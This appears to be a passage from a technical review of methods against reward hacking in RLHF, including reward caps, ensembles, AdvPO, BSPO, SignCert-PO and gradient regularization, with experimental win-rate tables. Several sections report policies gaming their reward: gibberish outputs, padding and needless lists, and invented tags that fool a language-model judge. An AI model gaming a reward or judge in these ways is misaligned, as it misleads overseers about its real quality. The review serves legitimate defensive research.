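For the second, they tried a function that starts slowly, σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the lead over the reference. Its slope at z = 0 is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid. Policies trained with it improved more slowly and later hacked the reward. The function is steepest at a lead of 3 points, so it rewards gains most in a range where the scores may already be unreliable. The test shows that this is a bad place for the steep part, but it doesn't establish how fast a reward should level off, which Fu and colleagues call an open question.

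### Win rates with and without shaping

The main comparison used Google's Gemma2-2B model and about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The reward model predicted about 70 percent of held-out preferences correctly. DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained policy's responses with those of the starting policy. In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores.

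| Method | Reward used in training | Result with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | r | Severe hacking |
| Fixed ceiling | min(r, 5) | Less hacking |
| Clip | r, limited to between μ − s and μ + s | Hacking |
| Meanstd | (r − μ)/s | Hacking |
| Minmax | (r − lowest)/(highest − lowest) | Stable for one pass through the data, then declined |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref), 85th percentile | Hacking |
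| PAR | Average of σ(r − r_ref) | Highest win rate, stable for two passes |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate after one pass was 70.8 percent with PAR, 67.0 percent with Minmax, 0.1 percent with no shaping and zero with Clip. The unshaped policy had stopped writing usable answers. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one unshaped policy produced a string of phrases about cosmic threads and celestial gardens.

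These figures overstate the gain in the best achievable quality because they compare policies at a fixed point in training, after the unshaped run had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has little effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. PAR mainly helps by keeping quality high for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop training.

Clip failed even though it caps the score, perhaps because its limits follow the running mean, which rises as the policy finds higher scores. In the unshaped and clipped runs, hacking began at a proxy reward of about 6, so a fixed ceiling of 5 would have taken effect earlier.

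The log-sigmoid's failure is harder to explain, since it levels off above its reference at almost the same rate as the sigmoid. But its reference is higher, so the reward keeps rising at larger scores. It also has no lower limit, which may make the critic's task harder. Wang and colleagues had better results with the log-sigmoid using other models and a range of KL penalties, so the two studies don't settle which function is better in general.

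### Later tests

A 2026 revision of Fu and colleagues' study extends the tests to four base models and more training algorithms, using dialogue data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, the unshaped reward led to hacking on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero. PAR stayed stable on all three. On Qwen3-4B, neither reward caused a collapse and PAR had no clear benefit.

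The effect was weaker with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent without shaping. With PAR it ended near 62 percent, but it still fell while the reward rose. On Qwen3-4B, the unshaped reward ended with a slightly higher win rate than PAR, at 84 percent against 81. DPO reached about 74 percent on Llama3.1-8B and often did better than GRPO with or without PAR.

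Two authors also judged 200 of the PAR comparisons. One found that the policy won 70.0 percent and the other 71.5 percent, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5 percent. This supports GPT-5-nano's overall win rate for PAR, but doesn't check the difference between PAR and the unshaped reward.

A bounded reward can still be hacked. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models with 2 to 8 billion parameters that answer questions about images received +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A stronger model classed 48 to 53 percent of their responses as reward hacking after training with GRPO, and 67 to 68 percent after training with RLOO, a related algorithm that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

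### Best-of-n selection ignores the cap

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, which any strictly increasing function preserves. Reshaping the scores with such a function, including PAR, therefore leaves the selected response unchanged for every n. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive the same invariance from a formula that expresses best-of-n quality through score ranks. With n = 64, the winner has nearly an even chance of coming from the highest-scoring 1 percent of the policy's responses, and reshaping the scores doesn't change which responses those are.

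Hard clipping isn't strictly increasing, so it can turn different scores into ties. Suppose four responses score 43.8, 6.1, 5.4 and 2.0, and the first is gibberish. With a ceiling of 5, the first three tie. Random tie-breaking then selects the gibberish one time in three instead of every time, but it also makes the 6.1 and 5.4 responses equally likely to be selected. If only the gibberish had scored above 5, it would still have won. A sigmoid can create ties too, because in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic its output rounds to exactly 1 for any lead above about 17 points.

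Reshaping does affect which response ranks highest when a developer adds several scores together. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness. Another has chances of 45 and 99 percent. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but after the log-sigmoid the balanced response has the higher total, because an excellent score on one quality can no longer make up for a poor one on the other.

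For a single score, limiting n is more useful than limiting the score. Gui and colleagues use responses of known correctness to estimate the n at which quality starts to fall, and cap n there. In their tests on public sets of responses, such declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

### How standardisation restores the prize

Standard GRPO subtracts the mean of the group's rewards from each reward and then divides by their standard deviation. The division rescales any differences left after the cap. The table shows a group of four responses, the first of which is gibberish that scores 26 points above the reference.

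| Lead over reference | Raw, minus mean | Raw, standardised | PAR reward | PAR, minus mean | PAR, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | +19.5 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +0.38 | +1.38 |
| 1 | −5.5 | −0.49 | 0.73 | +0.11 | +0.39 |
| 0 | −6.5 | −0.58 | 0.50 | −0.13 | −0.46 |
| −1 | −7.5 | −0.66 | 0.27 | −0.36 | −1.31 |

The sigmoid cuts the gibberish's advantage by a factor of 52 without standardisation, but only from 1.73 to 1.38 with standardisation. The cap still helps somewhat, because the best genuine response now has a positive advantage, although the gibberish still has the largest. Ono and colleagues emphasise the sign of the advantage. No strictly increasing function can change that sign for the highest score in a group, because the highest score stays the highest and so always lies above the mean.

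The rescaling is stronger when every response is near the cap. If the leads are 26, 4, 3.5 and 3 points, the PAR rewards run only from 0.95 to 1.00. The gibberish, which has the 26-point lead, gets a reward only 0.024 above the mean, yet its standardised advantage is 1.37, almost the same as before. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per group, standardisation keeps only the sign of the difference, so a strictly increasing cap has no effect.

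Standardisation also acts as a cap, since no advantage in a group of K responses can exceed √(K − 1), or 1.73 for four responses. This may be one reason why unshaped GRPO was more stable than unshaped PPO and PAR added less to GRPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation treats every score as equally reliable. The division can therefore amplify an unreliable difference as readily as a reliable one.

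Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this amplification an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking in image generators, whose pictures became too dark or too saturated as scores rose. They argue that clipping the advantage afterwards only makes updates smaller. They instead compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward. Win rates are bounded and need no reference response. But even a trivial difference counts as a full win, so the method depends on the pairwise model being more reliable on close comparisons than the original scores were.

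Developers can avoid the problem by leaving out the division, as Dr.GRPO does. The cap then keeps its full effect on the size of the update.

### What a cap costs

A cap limits deserved high scores as well as undeserved ones. Under PAR, raising a response's score from level with the reference to 2 points above it adds 0.38 to the reward. Raising it from 5 to 7 points above the reference adds 0.006, about 66 times less. If the scores are right, the policy gets little extra reward for turning a good answer into an excellent one. The sigmoid is equally flat far below the reference, so very bad responses also get a weak training signal. The log-sigmoid avoids this second problem because it is nearly linear there.

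The loss matters less where high scores carry little information. Fu and colleagues found that the predicted preference for a response tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. The sigmoid still has almost two thirds of its maximum slope there, so PAR continues to reward gains well above 0.8, where the predictions are less reliable.

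The right cap also depends on the policy. Wang and colleagues explain that if the reference is too low, the reward levels off while the policy still has much to learn, and if it is too high, the raw score stays almost unchanged. *InfAlign* (2024) converts each score into its rank among the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, which avoids choosing a level on the score's own scale. But any response that outscores all of those responses gets the maximum of 1, whether it is excellent or gibberish.

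A reference that suits the start of training may also become too easy later, when most of the policy's responses beat it. Replacing it with newer responses would restore the training signal, but if those responses already exploit the reward model, the new reference would raise the cap and again reward further exploitation.

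## Discounting scores that are easily overturned

A cap treats all high scores alike, whether or not they are well founded. Other defences try to identify the doubtful scores and reduce their influence on training. Most leave the reward model unchanged and estimate whether a slightly different model would give similar scores.

### Several reward models instead of one

The most direct way to find out is to train more than one reward model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the head and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

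Suppose the five models score response A at 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2 and 7.0, and all score response B at 2.5. A has the higher mean, 3.0 to 2.5, because one model badly overrates it, but B has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 1.8. The variance of A's scores is about 4, so with λ = 0.5 its penalised score is about 1.0, below B's, which stays at 2.5 because the models agree on it.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Under best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500, the gold reward never declined with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was up to about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean,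 and up to about 75 percent higher when they were noisy. These gains are measured at the end of optimisation, so they include any decline in the single model's gold reward after its peak.

With PPO, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance only reduced overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

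The undetermined constant for each prompt complicates these rules. If one member's scores on legal questions are all 10 points lower than the others', the minimum nearly always comes from that member, and the other four have almost no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

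### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement is useful only if the ensemble members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five copies of T5, a language model from Google, from scratch at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged under optimisation, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Two models from different runs chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time.

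Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to score the outputs selected by one another too highly. An ensemble whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, like the one Coste and colleagues used, therefore misses some errors that a more varied one would catch. In best-of-n selection for summaries, the win rate over the original policy was 85.3 percent with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 90 percent with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Evaluation by a separate language model revealed more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

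Even the more varied ensemble missed several hacks. Policies trained to be helpful began to write lists in about half of their answers, although only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to agreement among all members. But for lists, only three of the five members drove the share to about 50 percent when used alone. The ensemble in that test averaged its members' scores, so a more cautious rule might have done somewhat better.

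Averaging and variance penalties do not remove errors that all ensemble members share. Suppose the error of member i is s + eᵢ, where s is the shared error and eᵢ is independent of the others. Averaging k members divides the variance of the independent part by k but leaves s unchanged, and the variance across members depends only on the eᵢ. If all five members overrate lists by exactly 2 points, the variance penalty is zero and even the minimum score is 2 points too high. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that, as the ensemble grows, the optimal policy converges to the one that is optimal for the members' average reward, including any bias they share. Adv-RM also misses shared errors because they do not affect the variance across members.

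An ensemble also multiplies the memory and computation that scoring requires. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by putting three linear heads on one shared network. In a test with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, policies trained with the shared network reached a similar gold reward to those trained with three separate models. But the three heads take the same hidden state as input, so their scores cannot differ over anything that the shared network fails to represent.

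### Comparing a response with the training data

A reward model may also be unreliable on a response simply because it saw nothing similar in training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate this from a single model's last layer. If h is the hidden state that the head reads, the uncertainty of the score is

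U = b√(hᵀM⁻¹h), where M = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over the training responses

The constant b sets the overall scale, and the small term λI ensures that M has an inverse. M is large in directions where the training responses often have large values, so U is small there. Suppose h has two entries and M is 10,000 in the first direction and 100 in the second, with no cross terms. With b = 1, a response with h = (10, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with h = (0, 10) has an uncertainty of 1, even though the two hidden states have the same length.

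Their method, AdvPO, does not subtract U from each score. It considers every head w′ that is close enough to the trained head w, as measured by M, and trains the policy against the one that is worst for the policy as a whole. Let g be the average hidden state of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's worst-case lead over the references is

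w · g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The penalty depends on how far the average response has moved in unfamiliar directions, so deviations in opposite directions cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising every response separately, which can prevent real improvements to the policy.

GPT-4 and human labelers compared responses from 7-billion-parameter policies trained with AdvPO and with versions of PPO. On summaries, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO in 75 percent of comparisons and lost 18 percent. On dialogue, it won 31 percent and lost 20 percent, with the rest tied. The reference responses account for much of the gain on summaries. Against a version of PPO that used the same references without the pessimism, AdvPO won 55 percent and lost 39 percent.

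The uncertainty estimate relies on the theory of infinitely wide networks and covers errors in the head's weights. If the hidden state doesn't encode what makes a response bad, no head can correct the score, and U may still be small. Computing M also requires the reward model's training data, which developers often lack when they use a model someone else released.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) check individual tokens instead. Their method, BSPO, treats a token as supported if it could plausibly come next in the reward model's training responses. They found that a proxy reward model and the gold model agreed on 75.9 percent of comparisons when the policy's responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1 percent when they contained unsupported ones. BSPO steers the policy away from unsupported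 tokens by assigning them the lowest possible value, and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged.

BSPO requires a reward model with a second output that predicts the next token, so it does not work with an unmodified scalar model. It also offers little protection against an overrated feature that is common in the training data, such as padding or needless lists, because every token in such text can be plausible.

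### How far the head must move to reverse an advantage

Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, which measures how much the reward model's head would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage, and with it the direction of the update. It uses only the head's weights and the responses that policy training already generates, so it needs no extra reward models or training data.

Let h be the hidden state of one response and h̄ the average hidden state of its group. Each score is w · h + b, so when the group's mean score is subtracted, the bias b cancels and the advantage is

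A = w · (h − h̄)

If the head's weights change from w to w + δ, the advantage changes by δ · (h − h̄). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖δ‖D, where D = ‖h − h̄‖ is the distance of the response from the group mean. The sign therefore cannot flip until ‖δ‖ reaches

R = |A| / D

Ono and colleagues call R the certified sign-preservation radius. A response with an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 10 has a radius of 0.05. This radius is exact, because a change of that size in the direction opposite to h − h̄ reduces the advantage to zero.

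To turn the radius into a training signal, they allow the weights to change by up to a budget e and use the least favourable advantage that could result. A positive advantage falls by eD and a negative one rises by eD. In both cases, the result is the original advantage multiplied by

1 − eD/|A| = 1 − e/R

With e = 0.02, the response above keeps an advantage of 0.5 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.3, so its weight is 0.6. The table shows the calculation for a whole group with the same budget.

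| Advantage | Distance from group mean | Radius | Weight | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.6 | +0.30 |
| +0.1 | 10 | 0.010 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| −0.2 | 8 | 0.025 | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| −0.4 | 8 | 0.050 | 0.6 | −0.24 |

The second response has a negative weight because its radius is smaller than the budget. Ono and colleagues do not set such weights to zero, so training makes this response less likely even though the reward model scored it above average.

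The method sets the budget separately for each batch, so that a chosen fraction of the responses have a radius below it. Training goes against the reward model's judgment on these responses, which made up 40 percent of each batch in the best setting for the smallest policy. Because the fraction is fixed in advance, the method reverses the same share of judgments whether the reward model is excellent or poor.

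### What the radius certifies

The certificate covers changes to the weights w of the linear head, not changes to the text, which alter h. The method takes the idea of a certified radius from randomized smoothing. Adding normal noise to w would give the same radius, but the formula needs no sampling because the advantage is linear in w.

The certificate does not cover changes to the earlier layers either, though these can also alter the advantage. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the radius for all the model's parameters is never larger than the radius for the head alone. They tested whether the head's radius still predicts which signs are stable. Its rank correlation with how often the sign survived was 0.72 when they added random noise to every weight and 0.67 when they added it to the input embeddings. Some correlation is expected, since almost any disturbance is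 less likely to reverse a large advantage than a small one. Random noise is also a much weaker test than a deliberate search for changes that reverse the sign.

An advantage can have a stable sign that is still wrong. Because A = w · (h − h̄), the radius equals ‖w‖ · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between w and h − h̄. The distance ‖h − h̄‖ cancels out, so the radius depends only on how closely the response's deviation lines up with the head. Ono and colleagues illustrate the method with an artificial example in which the overrated responses score highly because they differ greatly from the others in features that the reward model weights lightly. These responses have small radii. But if a reward model has learned to weight length heavily, padding a response moves h along w, and the response's undeserved advantage will have a large radius.

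### How SignCert-PO performed

Ono and colleagues compared the methods using a gold reward, which came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the 1- and 1.5-billion-parameter policies and from GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table shows the percentage of the time that the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response. The baseline is Dr.GRPO. The three-member ensemble uses the variance-based approach of Coste and colleagues.

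| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Baseline | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
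| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings. The exception was Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, where BSPO scored 78.3 percent and SignCert-PO scored 66.0 percent, no better than the baseline. Its lead was small for the 3-billion-parameter policies. Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code, so the originals might have performed differently.

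The ensemble's 6.1 percent is worse than no policy training, which conflicts with the results of Coste and colleagues. Its members were smaller than the reward model the other methods used, but an ensemble of three full-sized members did no better, at 5.9 percent. Coste and colleagues found that four or five members worked better than three, and they also used a different algorithm and different training data. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, but neither study isolates the cause.

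SignCert-PO's 39-point lead over the baseline with Pythia 1B comes largely from avoiding a collapse. The baseline's win rate peaked at 55.8 percent during training and SignCert-PO's at 62.1 percent, so a developer who knew when to stop would have gained about 6 points from the method. But SignCert-PO still had a win rate of 60.0 percent at the end of training, without anyone choosing when to stop.

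Most of the improvement also remains without the distance D. When Ono and colleagues based the weights only on the size of the advantage, which amounts to moving every advantage towards zero by the same amount, the win rate was 54.3 percent. Much of the method's benefit seems to come from ignoring or reversing small advantages. Including the distance adds about 6 points.

SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a very small KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. With coefficients of 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than the baseline at the same penalty. Both take about 7.5 seconds per training step, compared with 10.9 seconds for AdvPO.

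Choosing the settings is a larger practical problem. For every method, Ono and colleagues chose the settings with the highest gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold reward cannot do. The best fraction of reversed responses differed widely between models. With Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 20.3 percent at a fraction of 0.1 to 60.0 percent at 0.4. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, it was highest at 0.1 and fell from 66.0 to 53.6 percent as the fraction rose to 0.5. Using Qwen's best fraction for Pythia would have lost the whole benefit, and using Pythia's for Qwen would have lost several points.

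SignCert-PO's advantage over the baseline also depends on the amount of preference data. The results above for Pythia 1B used about 116,000 comparisons. With ten times as many, SignCert-PO's best setting won 77.9 percent and the baseline 55.3 percent. With 2.3 million, the reward model had begun to overfit, and the baseline did better, winning 64.1 percent to SignCert-PO's 56.1 percent. These larger tests used one training run per setting, so some of the variation may be chance.

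The ranking of the methods does not seem to depend on the gold model. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model unrelated to the others in the study, was used to judge the Pythia 1B policies. SignCert-PO had a win rate of 43.7 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for AdvPO and 13.3 percent for the baseline.

### Steering the policy away from sharp peaks

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) change where the policy settles instead of estimating how reliable individual scores are. They hypothesize that reward hacking often involves the policy reaching a sharp peak, where the reward is high but falls steeply if the policy changes slightly.

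Their argument links flatness to accuracy. If small changes to the policy's weights barely affect its average reward, small changes to its responses should rarely cause a large jump in score. Suppose true quality changes by at most L per unit of distance between responses. Two responses within a distance δ of each other then differ in quality by at most Lδ. If the reward model separates them by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, it must be wrong about the gap. When a fraction P of the policy's response pairs are of this kind, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

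2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 2 × (0.953 − 0.622)² × 0.1, or about 0.022.

The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy is a normal distribution, and neither assumption holds for text. It also requires a measure of distance under which quality changes slowly, which is hard to define for text. The argument for discounting easily overturned scores in language models therefore depends on experiments.

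The method, gradient regularization, subtracts a penalty proportional to ‖∇J‖² from the training objective, where ∇J is the gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's weights. Calculating the penalty's gradient exactly would take a lot of computation, so Ackermann and colleagues compute ∇J once, move the weights a small step along it, and compute it again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the step size, approximates the correction they need. In one experiment, this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

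They found a related effect in reference resets, an existing technique that periodically replaces the KL penalty's frozen reference with the current policy. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, and as it shrank, the reward model's loss on the policy's responses fell. On summaries, resets raised Pythia 1B's gold win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. Weakening the KL penalty instead did not achieve the same result.

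Standard GRPO with a tuned KL penalty achieved the 62.2 percent, which is higher than SignCert-PO's 60.0 percent on the same task with the same gold model. The figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different amounts of preference data and different training settings. But ordinary training can evidently do much better than the 21.0 percent baseline that SignCert-PO improved on.

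The next table compares gradient regularization with a KL penalty and with no penalty, using Qwen2.5 policies. The figures for the learned reward model are win rates on general instructions, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The figures for the other two rewards are the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
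|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule-based check | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The largest gains came with the language-model judge, even though it could see the correct answer. Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. With learned reward models, the gains over a KL penalty were smaller: 1.6 points for the two smaller policies and 6.4 for the largest. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the KL coefficient in the reward-model tests but not in the mathematics tests, where a better coefficient might have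 narrowed the gap.

Rule-based checks were harder to fool, but the policy could still favour the easiest part of the reward. On GSM8K, an unpenalised policy focused on earning points for correct formatting. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the unpenalised policy's accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent after the first 250 steps, while the regularised policy's rose from 15.4 to 16.2 percent.

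Avoiding sharp peaks does not help with errors that are wide and smooth, such as a reward model steadily rewarding extra length. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat but wrong region, where a small gradient would be a misleading sign of safety. They did not see this in their experiments.
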